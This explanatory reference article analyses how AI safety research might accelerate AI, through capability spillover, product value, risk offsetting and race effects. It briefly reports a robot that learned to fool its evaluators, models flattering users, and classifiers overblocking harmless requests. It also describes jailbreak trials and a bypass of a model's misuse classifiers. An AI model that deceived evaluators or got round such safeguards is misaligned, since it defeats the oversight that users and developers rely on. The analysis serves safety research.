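# How AI safety research could speed up AI: direct spillover, product value, risk-tolerance offsetting and race effects

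## By what routes could safety research speed up AI?

AI safety research is technical work that aims to reduce the harm AI systems might do through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. The people who do and fund this work generally expect it to lower risk, but some also worry that it may lead companies to build and release powerful systems sooner than they otherwise would. Faster development would leave safety researchers with less of the time they need to work with each generation of systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the contest to build artificial general intelligence, points out that if new systems replace old ones twice as quickly, researchers can use any given level of AI for safety work for only half as long.

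Safety research could speed up AI through at least four mechanisms, though people often treat them as one. They can operate separately and sometimes counteract each other.

### Safety research, capabilities, perceived risk, restraint

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into four areas. Robustness work helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring work helps people spot hazards such as misuse or hidden behaviour. Alignment work tries to make the systems themselves less hazardous, for example by making them less deceptive. Systemic safety work deals with risks from the systems' surroundings, such as malicious applications of AI.

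These definitions are based on purpose. A definition based on effect would settle the question in advance, since work that turned out to raise risk would not count as safety research. But a definition based on purpose can still let in capabilities work. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) points out that work from a safety team tends to be labelled safety research by default, and that grant applicants have a reason to describe capabilities work in safety terms. Some work labelled safety research will therefore speed up AI because it is actually capabilities research.

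Capabilities are what AI systems can do. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines a system as more capable if it performs better at some set of tasks, or equally well on average over a wider set. People also use the word for how well someone can get what they want out of a system. This section uses the narrower sense, because under the looser one any gain in obedience is a capability gain by definition, which makes it too easy to conclude that safety research advances capabilities.

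Perceived risk is the risk a developer believes it is taking, which may differ from the actual risk. Restraint is how much slower a developer chooses to go than it could, because of risk. It isn't obvious that any restraint exists. A commenter on Philip Trammell's *notes on risk compensation* (2024) doubted that there was "meaningful restraint" anywhere in the world at the time. Trammell mostly agreed, but thought there was a good chance that would change once developers could build systems that were both enormously valuable and enormously dangerous.

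Later events fit his argument. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Fortune reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development in response to safety concerns (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The large run restarted on 28 August with new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A few weeks at one company is thin evidence about an industry, but OpenAI could have trained faster, held back because of what it believed about risk, and resumed after improving its safeguards.

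### The four routes

Direct spillover occurs when a developer reuses a safety result to make AI systems more capable, regardless of what anyone believes about risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the resulting gain a capabilities externality. For example, the developers of Hyena, a language-model design that handles longer texts, wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network.

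In the product-value route, safety work makes AI products more useful or acceptable to customers, and the extra revenue pays for faster development. A chatbot that reliably does what its users ask will sell better than one that doesn't, and the developer can spend the proceeds on computing power for the next model.

Risk-tolerance offsetting, or offsetting, happens when a developer believes risk has fallen and so builds or deploys faster, which cancels some or all of the safety gain. For example, a company might install a better monitoring system and then release a model it had been holding back. Offsetting is a form of risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when protection improves, which researchers first studied in road safety.

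The race effect occurs when safety work changes the positions or choices of competing developers, and so changes how fast each one moves. For example, a published safeguard might let a trailing company deploy a system it had held back, and the leader might then cut its own testing short to stay ahead.

One piece of research can speed up AI by several routes at once. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on making AI systems more transparent and easier to control, includes a risk sheet that required the researchers to name a way their work might hasten catastrophe. They answered that people might worry less about deceptive alignment (a model behaving well to hide other aims), which might encourage developers or countries to race harder. This harm would come from risk-tolerance offsetting and the race effect, even if nobody reused the technique to build a more capable model.

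### An accounting of pace

The accounting that follows is a bookkeeping device made for this reference, and no published model stands behind it. A developer's pace depends on its know-how, its resources, its restraint and its rivals' pace:

pace = F(know-how, resources) − restraint

Here F is the fastest the developer could go. Restraint depends on perceived risk and on how fast rivals are moving. Direct spillover raises F by adding to the developer's know-how, and product value raises it by adding to resources. With offsetting, the developer perceives less risk and so shows less restraint. When rivals speed up, the race effect may lead the developer to give up restraint even if its view of the danger stays the same.

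Suppose a developer could improve its systems by 10 units a year but limits itself to 7 out of concern about risk. If an interpretability result suggests a better architecture that raises the possible improvement to 12 units, and the developer still holds back 3, its pace rises to 9. The pace would also rise to 9 if a monitoring tool added nothing to the developer's know-how but led it to hold back only 1 unit. An outsider who sees only the pace can't tell these cases apart, but keeping the architectural insight secret would have prevented only the first acceleration.

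Safety work can also slow AI progress. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) that it monitors, which it then can't use to advance AI. Safety research therefore may not speed up AI on net.

There is also a real case of a developer's restraint depending on its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic, another leading developer, once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control it. Anthropic rolled back that commitment in February 2026. Axios quotes the company on what follows if one developer pauses to implement safety measures.

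A developer's restraint depends on the risk it perceives, so offsetting can occur if the developer believes risk has fallen, even when it hasn't. A real improvement that nobody notices gives the developer no reason to speed up.

A safety technique can therefore have an effect through one route but not another, which is the main reason for separating them. Suppose a safeguard has no capability use and would cut the chance of a catastrophe in some project from 4 percent to 2 percent if the developer changed nothing else. The developer then deploys the system more widely, which raises the chance to 3.5 percent. This cancels 1.5 points of the expected 2-point reduction, an offset share of 75 percent. If the chance had risen to 4 percent, the offset would have been full, and at 5 percent the danger would have been greater than before the safeguard. A researcher who checked only whether the technique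 raised benchmark scores would have found no problem in any of these cases.

If a developer already goes as fast as it can, a safety result with a large spillover still speeds it up by adding to its know-how. This involves no risk-tolerance offsetting, because the developer had no restraint to give up.

### How earlier writers divided the ground

Hendrycks and Mazeika were mainly concerned with direct spillover. They note that a researcher can improve a model's score on a safety metric with or without also improving its general capabilities. If capabilities also improve, the effect on overall safety is unclear, because a more intelligent model may be better at avoiding failures but may also do more damage. They separately mention the objection that safety work will create a false perception of safety and bring deployment forward. They reply that many companies at the time had no credible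 safety efforts, though the field should be on guard in future. That reply is weaker now, because safety work at the largest developers visibly affects what they train and when. It also addresses only mistaken beliefs about safety, but a developer that has measured a safety gain correctly can still offset it by taking more risk.

Guest and colleagues give a fuller account for governments, foundations and other bodies that fund alignment in the public interest. They describe four problems that could make such funding counterproductive.

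The relative progress problem arises when alignment work advances capabilities more than it advances safeguards. Guest and colleagues see several ways for this to happen. More useful systems attract investment and help with research on their successors. Alignment research may yield insights into how to build more capable models. Researchers who want to advance capabilities may obtain money meant for alignment. And talk of AI's dangers may convince people of its power and draw them into building it; Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI all began, to varying degrees, out of concern about large-scale AI risks. But Guest and colleagues suspect that incidental insights add little when so many people already pursue capabilities on purpose, and that talk of danger adds little when AI's power already gets so much attention.

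A false sense of security can take three forms. First, people may think a particular system is better aligned than it is. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluators. Second, a technique may work on present systems but fail on later, more capable ones, so people may wrongly infer from low risk today that risk will stay low. Guest and colleagues even suggest that Microsoft's failure to use existing techniques on its erratic Bing chatbot in 2023 may have been good for the world, because the episode spread awareness of the problem without doing much harm. Third, developers may do work that is meant more to look like safety than to provide it.

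The dangerous valley problem can arise without anyone making a mistake, because a developer bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer gains 1 from deploying a system and loses 10 in a catastrophe, while society gains 5 and loses 500. The developer will deploy if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent, but society would want deployment only below 1 percent. At 20 percent, the developer does not deploy. If alignment research lowers the chance to 5 percent, the developer deploys, and society faces a 5 percent risk where it had faced none from deployment. Research that lowered the chance to half a percent would have made deployment worthwhile for society too. Guest and colleagues add that the same problem can arise earlier, when a developer decides whether to start or continue a training run.

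Finally, the bad principal problem arises when the actor an AI system obeys wants to misuse it. One example is a totalitarian government with a well-aligned surveillance system.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2024 that safety and alignment advances almost always bring powerful AI closer. Once someone finds a better way to make a system do what people want, companies use it almost immediately, both in products and in tools for their own engineers. An obedient model can help write the code for an unsafe one, and a truthful model can answer its builders' questions. Interpretability helps developers understand what they are building, and so build it faster, and it may also intensify races. Critch didn't conclude that such research is bad. He thinks shorter timelines can sometimes make people safer, for example by leaving less time to accumulate computing power that a later system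 could suddenly exploit. He asks researchers to think about who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them.

He bases this on some fifteen years of watching the field, without a count of cases, so "almost always" is his judgement. The commercial argument is strong for work that makes systems more obedient. It is weaker for what Guest and colleagues call model organisms of misalignment, which are deliberate small-scale demonstrations of how alignment can fail, because there seems to be little market for them.

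The two accounts map onto the four routes roughly as follows.

| Problem or reason | Nearest route |
|---|---|
| Guest and colleagues: usefulness attracts investment | Product value |
| Guest and colleagues: useful systems help build their successors | Direct spillover, loosely |
| Guest and colleagues: alignment work yields capability insights | Direct spillover |
| Guest and colleagues: alignment money goes to capabilities work | None |
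| Guest and colleagues: talk of danger draws people into AI | Race effect, in part |
| Guest and colleagues: false sense of security | Offsetting, with perceived risk below actual risk |
| Guest and colleagues: dangerous valley | Offsetting, even with accurate beliefs |
| Guest and colleagues: bad principal | None |
| Critch: companies ship products sooner | Product value |
| Critch: companies build better internal tools | Direct spillover, loosely |
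| Critch: interpretability speeds development and may intensify races | Direct spillover and race effect |

Some cases don't fit these routes well. Suppose an alignment technique improves a coding assistant, and the developer uses the assistant to speed up its own research. This use brings in no money from customers, so it isn't product value, and the technique doesn't go into the design of the next model either. Direct spillover is the closest fit because the gain changes what the developer can do and doesn't depend on anyone's view of risk. Alignment funding that ends up paying for capabilities work is a failure of grant-making and doesn't involve a safety result. Someone with bad aims who controls an AI may do great harm without speeding up AI development.

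Relative progress is the most mixed of Guest and colleagues' categories. Besides knowledge and money, it covers offsetting and race effects. They argue that alignment makes systems more useful partly because a developer who sees lower risk will feel comfortable deploying a system in more places, which is offsetting. They also mention that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared and put far more effort into AI products. This is a race effect, because a useful product changed a rival's behaviour.

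Safety work by outsiders may lead a developer to do less safety work of its own. Trammell calls this crowding out and distinguishes it from risk compensation, a distinction that neither map includes. Crowding out would free resources, but it would speed up AI only if the developer spent them on capabilities.

Critch's list is also incomplete, because none of his reasons depends on what a developer believes about risk. If he is right, safety research would speed up even developers that aren't holding back because of risk, and any offsetting would be an additional speedup.

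## When is a safety result itself a capability?

A safety result becomes a capability when somebody uses it to build a stronger system. In interpretability, for example, researchers might work out what some part of a trained network does. Another team could then turn the finding into a small test, see that a competing design fails it, and change the design until it passes. If the test was good, the new design also does better on real text.

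Methods for supervising models can improve capabilities without being redesigned. Scalable oversight is research on how to give reliable feedback to systems whose work people can't fully check. One approach is to grade each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. A grader that can spot a bad step in a long proof might help people catch a model that is mistaken or deceptive. But a developer can also use the grades as a training reward, which makes the model better at proofs. *Safetywashing* criticizes researchers' increasing use of "scalable oversight" to mean step-by-step feedback and better mathematics scores. It also reports the argument that such research was always going to serve capabilities, because a developer that trains models past human level will run out of useful human labels and need better supervision whether or not it cares about safety.

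### The H3 language model

H3 is a useful case because its designers published their tests and recorded where the ideas came from. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) wanted a rival to the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. A Transformer uses attention, which compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model instead carries forward a running summary of the text, so its computation grows almost in proportion to length. State space models were expected to need less computation, but they were worse at language than Transformers.

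To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two tasks based on an interpretability study of induction heads, which are parts of a Transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In that study, Catherine Olsson and her co-authors had argued that this kind of copying accounts for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. In the induction head task, a special marker appears somewhere in a string of symbols and again at the end, and the model has to give the symbol that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model gets pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then the letter "a", and has to answer "2".

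Small models with attention scored 100 percent on both the induction head task and the associative recall task. S4D, an existing state space design, scored 35.6 percent on the first and 86.0 percent on the second. Gated State Spaces, another existing design, scored 6.8 and 78.0 percent. Guessing would have scored 5 and 25 percent.

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities: storing a token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across a sequence. They built H3 to supply both. In the simplest case the output of an H3 layer is

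Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and each SSM is a small state space model. Take the string above. The shift model delays K by one position, so when the "2" arrives, the preceding "a" is still available for comparison. Multiplying by V lets the "2" through because an "a" came just before it, and the diagonal model stores it. When "a" comes up again at the end, multiplying by Q releases the "2". H3 scored 100 percent on the induction head task and 99.8 percent on associative recall.

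It also did better on real text. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters in the same way and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Design | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 20.6 | does not apply |

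The interpretability work clearly contributed something, but it's harder to say how much. Fu and colleagues write that such explorations "have informed the design of H3" and their choice of tests. H3 alone beats Gated State Spaces by 3 points, but that lead also reflects ideas from elsewhere. The multiplications come from linear attention, an earlier approximation to attention that needs less compute, and the diagonal model comes from S4D. Associative recall is also older than the induction-head study, since Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for it, though they say the later study inspired both of their tests.

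When both designs get two attention layers, H3's lead shrinks to 0.2 points. Yet this hybrid is the version that beat the Transformer and that Fu and colleagues scaled up to 2.7 billion parameters. The pure version, which relied most on the new layer, did poorly on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Without examples in the prompt, it averaged 40.4, against 50.1 and 50.8 for two Transformers of the same size and 53.9 for the hybrid. The paper's other main contribution, a faster way to run state space models on graphics chips, did not come from interpretability.

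My reading would be too generous to interpretability if it credited the whole 3 points, and too harsh if it credited none.

The induction-head findings helped the designers see what was missing, perhaps sooner than trial and error would have, but most of the design's components came from other research. Nobody has tested how much the findings helped by having a similar team attempt the same design without them.

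### Which safety scores rise with capability

A single case can't show how often safety and capability go together. *Safetywashing* tested more broadly whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable.

The researchers compared 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varied most between models, and used this sum as each model's capabilities score. It captured 70.8 percent of the variation. They arranged every safety scale so that higher meant safer, then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

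For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. The researchers treated anything below 0.40 as low.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Human preference between answers (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Questions used in scalable oversight work (GPQA, QuALITY) | 0.78, 0.89 |
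| Bias (CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval, ambiguous BBQ) | 0.29, 0.33, −0.37 |
| Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Ethical conduct in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. More capable models did better on tests of ethics knowledge and repeated fewer misconceptions, but they also flattered users more and correctly answered more questions on subjects that could help an attacker. That last result is almost true by definition, since the benchmark counts those correct answers against a model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 can't produce a weapon design.

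The name of a research area is a poor guide to where it falls. Calibration, for instance, is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Measured by root-mean-square calibration error, it correlated with accuracy at only 0.20. Measured by the Brier score, another standard metric, it correlated at 0.96. The reason is that

Brier score = squared calibration error + refinement term

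and the refinement term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A developer could therefore report a better Brier score as progress on calibration when its model had only learned more facts.

None of this proves that safety work caused capability gains, because the correlations compare models that differ in size, data and training. The ranking on TruthfulQA, for example, correlates at 0.83 with the computing power used in training. A developer that spends more on training can expect both its safety and capability scores to rise even if it does no safety work. Detecting spillover would require applying a safety technique to a fixed model and checking whether its capabilities changed.

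A low correlation between a safety benchmark and general capabilities also doesn't show that a line of research won't advance capabilities. *Safetywashing* left out transparency because the area had no well-established benchmarks, so its results don't apply to the kind of work that fed into H3. The induction-head study's effect on capabilities would have been hard to detect with any benchmark, because the gain appeared later, in a different model that another team built.

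The correlations are better evidence about where safety researchers should spend their time. If a safety property will improve with scale anyway, extra work on it may add little. *Safetywashing* recommends working on problems that persist or get worse with scale.

Later studies support separating safety from capability, but they also show that the separation depends heavily on what is measured. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguished accuracy, whether a model's beliefs are correct, from honesty, whether it states what it believes under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, whereas simple interventions on the models' internal representations did improve honesty.

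*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, likewise describes capability and safety gains as only partly correlated. It reports that fine-tuning for safe behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than greater general capability would predict. Such a result shows that the training had an effect that scale alone didn't, but it doesn't rule out some spillover from safety training to capability.

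In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one of these, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Specificity, the share of harmless records correctly identified as harmless, correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. The benchmark's headline metric was an even worse guide to safety, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 models with valid results.

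The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 among the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, but fell to 0.16 once they had tested 20. This is a reason to be careful with the moderate correlations in *Safetywashing*, which come from a similar number of models. The very high correlations are less likely to disappear, though newer models could still change them.

### How much harm does spillover do?

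Even if spillover is real, it may be too small to matter when researchers choose projects. One participant in an online debate among safety researchers proposed a rough estimate with three factors:

harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety, somewhere between 1 and 10 percent. B is how much a safety researcher who ignores spillover speeds up capabilities, relative to someone who works on capabilities directly, and is estimated at 10 percent. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month, and is estimated at 10.

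Suppose that when safety researchers advance their field by a month, they also advance capabilities by A × B months, and that each of those months does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. If B is 0.1 and C is 10, the harm is 1 percent of the benefit when A is 1 percent (0.01 × 0.1 × 10), and 10 percent of the benefit when A is 10 percent.

All three inputs are guesses, so it helps to see what happens when they change.

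| Inputs | Harm as a share of benefit, A = 1% | Harm as a share of benefit, A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate (B = 10%, C = 10) | 1% | 10% |
| Faster capabilities only twice as bad (C = 2) | 0.2% | 2% |
| Faster capabilities 100 times as bad (C = 100) | 10% | 100% |
| Safety work spills over as much as direct work (B = 100%) | 10% | 100% |
| Safety work spills over ten times as much (B = 1,000%) | 100% | 1,000% |

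The estimate's author thought the main disagreement was over B, and had the impression that many safety researchers would put it nearer 100 percent and some at ten times direct capabilities work for good alignment research. Spillover would rarely determine which project to choose at the lower figure, but at the highest it could cancel the entire benefit of safety research.

The author also thought that several corrections would make the estimated harm smaller. Capabilities research might account for less than 30 percent of what brings powerful AI closer, with computing power, product experience and a growing workforce supplying much of the rest. Avoiding spillover also slows safety research. If researchers gave up 30 percent of possible safety topics, they would lose more than 30 percent of their progress, because they would crowd into the remaining topics.

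But B is an average, so it could come mostly from a few large cases. Suppose 99 safety projects out of 100 have no spillover and one speeds up capabilities ten times as much as direct work would. B is still 10 percent. Most researchers could then ignore spillover, but it would be well worth identifying the one exception in advance, if possible, or withholding its results. H3 shows that B isn't zero, but one case can't show whether spillover is spread evenly or concentrated in a few results.

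Researchers also disagree about how to judge a project that has some spillover. One camp uses the ratio of safety to capabilities progress, and prefers projects with no measurable effect on general capabilities. The other subtracts the capabilities progress, weighted by how much harm it does, from the safety progress. For example, one project might yield 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, and another 1 unit of safety and none of capabilities. The second has the better ratio, but the first has the larger net benefit if a unit of capabilities does less than 9 times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. If the aim is to reduce total risk, subtraction is the better rule, though nobody knows what weight to use.

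The opposing side in the debate argued that people who speed up AI should face a much higher burden of proof. It considered "someone else would have done it soon" a weak excuse, because the field often overlooks obvious ideas. If every safety researcher relied on that excuse, the small accelerations would add up. It also argued that a small early gain can grow into a large one later.

The point about adding up doesn't count against the estimate, because A already covers the whole safety field. The point about early gains depends on how progress works. If capabilities grow exponentially at rate g, a one-off gain of a fraction m brings every later milestone forward by

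ln(1 + m) ÷ g

whether the gain comes early or late. If capabilities double every year, a 10 percent gain saves about seven weeks in either case. An early gain would save more time if growth itself sped up as capabilities rose. In a simple model where the growth rate is proportional to capability, a 10 percent gain removes one eleventh of the time remaining, which is a year if 11 years remain but only a month if 11 months do. So the objection has force if AI progress feeds on itself strongly enough, and much less if it doesn't.

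Some researchers argue that faster progress now slows progress later, because it uses up a capability overhang, meaning abilities that existing systems could have but that nobody has yet drawn out. In one illustrative calculation, a year of acceleration today brings dangerous AI only half a year closer. If time nearer to that point is twice as valuable for safety work, the acceleration does no net harm. Critics reply that drawing out hidden abilities itself advances capabilities, and may attract investment that speeds up everything else. The overhang argument is therefore a reason to lower C, though it does not reliably establish by how much.

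The three-factor estimate also leaves out risk-tolerance offsetting. It assumes that society keeps the whole benefit of safety research, whereas a developer may spend part of it on building or deploying faster. If s is the offset share, the harm from spillover becomes

A × B × C ÷ (1 − s)

as a share of the benefit that remains. An offset share of 75 percent would turn the estimate's 10 percent into 40 percent. At 100 percent no benefit would remain, and even a tiny spillover would make the work harmful on balance. A small value for B is therefore reassuring about direct spillover only.

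### Speeding up capabilities on purpose

By 2026 some safety researchers wanted to speed up certain capabilities deliberately. They hoped AI systems would take over much of alignment research before becoming capable of more dangerous things. To do this, the systems would need to reason well about questions without a checkable answer, as in philosophy or the early stages of a new science. A related proposal is to improve AI systems' strategic judgement, so that they might recognise when further self-improvement is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause.

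The low estimate of spillover doesn't support this plan, because it is based on the assumption that safety researchers speed up capabilities only incidentally, at a tenth of the rate of direct work. Here the capability is the goal, so B could be close to 100 percent for whatever part of the work carries over to AI research in general.

Critics expect much of this safety work to carry over to general capabilities. Current systems struggle with messy conceptual problems in alignment, and the same weakness limits them in AI research and development. Techniques can also spread well beyond their first use. Asking a model to think step by step seemed like a modest way to get better answers, but it helped inspire the training of reasoning models. Any general speedup would also leave less time for work that AI can't easily accelerate, such as building political support for a pause.

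The critics also object that a system skilled at alignment research is useful for that work only if people can trust it to do the work honestly. Current models still flatter users and depart from their instructions, and greater competence wouldn't fix that. If developers are going to improve conceptual reasoning anyway, they argue, safety researchers would do better to work on trustworthiness directly.

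Supporters can answer that the order in which capabilities arrive matters, and that getting a system that can do safety work slightly earlier might be worth some general acceleration. The critics concede that skill at philosophy may help alignment more than it helps AI development, but they doubt that anyone can improve it in isolation. They also see a tension in claiming that safety researchers can make rapid progress on a neglected capability but are too few to affect the wider field. If the work is that tractable and the skill is that general, other developers can use it too.

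Researchers could partly resolve the disagreement by training a model on philosophical or strategic reasoning and measuring whether it also improved at designing and running AI experiments. One critic has said they would change their mind if they saw successful examples of narrow improvement without a more general mechanism behind them.

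## Does safety speed up AI by making products more valuable?

A hospital won't buy a chatbot that sometimes invents drug doses, however good its other answers are. If safety researchers fix the fault, the hospital may buy the product, its insurer may agree to cover it, and a regulator may allow its use with patients. The extra revenue can pay for faster development. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both aims, lists help with product launches as one reason for capability researchers to work on alignment. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly and helped turn a language model into ChatGPT.

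The obstacle here is what other people will buy or allow, whereas in offsetting it is the developer's own view of the risk. So a developer that always thought its chatbot was safe enough can still speed up this way.

A safeguard can raise revenue by a larger percentage than it speeds up research. Suppose a safeguard raises revenue by 10 percent and the developer buys 10 percent more computing power for research. Research will probably speed up by less than 10 percent, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power. On that assumption, research speeds up by 4.9 percent, or by 2.5 percent if half the extra money is spent on other things.

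Even a fix that customers want may not speed a company up much. Companies already have a reason to fix faults that customers notice, so an outside researcher who supplies such a fix may only save them some time and money.

### Making a misuse filter cheap enough to use

A misuse classifier is a separate AI system that checks what users ask a model and what the model answers, and blocks exchanges that look harmful. Developers use classifiers because a model's own safety training doesn't always withstand jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around it. Anthropic trains its classifiers on a large set of artificial conversations, which its Claude models generate from a written list of what to allow and what to forbid. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed, but recipes for mustard gas are forbidden.

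Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes trials in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused so many harmless requests, and used so much computing power, that Anthropic thought it "might not be practical to deploy".

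An updated version of the classifiers was more commercially viable. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86 percent of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4 percent against a guarded one. The classifiers increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and raised computing costs by 23.7 percent. In a public trial, however, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

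Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these drawbacks still "limited the deployment viability" of the system. They redesigned it so that a linear probe screens every exchange. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, so it takes very little compute. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together.

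The table combines their results with the compute figures in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| Measure | 2025 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries | 19 | 5 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 points above an unguarded model | 0.05 percent |
| Added computing cost | 23.7 percent | about 1 percent |

The fall in cost is the best supported of these improvements. The later version's weakness rate is based on one weakness found in 198,000 attempts, and at the older rate testers would have expected only about four in that many attempts. The two refusal figures also measure slightly different things. Cunningham and colleagues' figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers assess real traffic without acting on it.

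If the added cost of safeguards falls from 23.7 to 1 percent, the same chips can serve about 22 percent more answers with safeguards (1.237 ÷ 1.01). The developer can sell the extra capacity or give it to its researchers. Anthropic says the probes build on its interpretability research, so such research can make a product cheaper to run even when nobody uses it to design a stronger model. But the developer saves money only if it would otherwise have run the expensive classifiers. If it would have sold the model without safeguards, adding them raises its cost by 1 percent.

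### Who was holding the model back?

Anthropic credits its classifiers with making one major release possible. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to some cyber defenders and critical software providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company would widen access only if it could build sufficient safeguards. In June it put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes the safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release".

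Fable's classifiers extend the company's earlier ones. They are meant to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing system. When a classifier detects one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable. Approved cyber defenders got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of these safeguards removed.

Until then, Anthropic had kept the model off general sale because it judged the risk too high. The release therefore looks like offsetting, although any extra revenue from Fable could speed up development through the product-value route.

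Three days later, on 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

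Anthropic didn't think the bypass was very dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

This is a much clearer example of the product-value route, because the developer needed a regulator's permission and its own view of the danger had hardly changed. It is uncertain how much the classifier contributed, because Anthropic had also spent those weeks reviewing the evidence with officials and announced that it would give the government expanded early access to future models. Safety work also slowed the product down, since the Amazon researchers' finding led to Fable being unavailable for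 nearly three weeks.

### Safeguards that customers dislike

A safeguard that gets a product onto the market can also make it less useful. Anthropic says that Fable's classifiers trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but they affect some users more than others. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model, so a drug company lost much more than an accountant did. The classifier that Anthropic added in June also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, as The Decoder's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also reports. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that users had complained about overblocking before.

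Monitoring can also make a product less attractive to customers. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and similar models for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) names data retention as one reason for the company's weaker third quarter, and puts revenue growth at "only" 45 percent over three months. He also blames several unpopular models and a strong competitor, and he doesn't estimate how much each factor mattered.

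So it isn't clear that the safeguards raised Fable's value on balance. They added a lot of commercial value if the alternative was no general release, but reduced it if regulators and customers would have tolerated an unfiltered release.

### From revenue to compute

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Fable can't have contributed much to that increase, because it was on sale for only a few days in that period. Anthropic's earlier models also had classifiers against some weapons-related requests, so part of the revenue may have depended on safeguards, but the total doesn't show how much.

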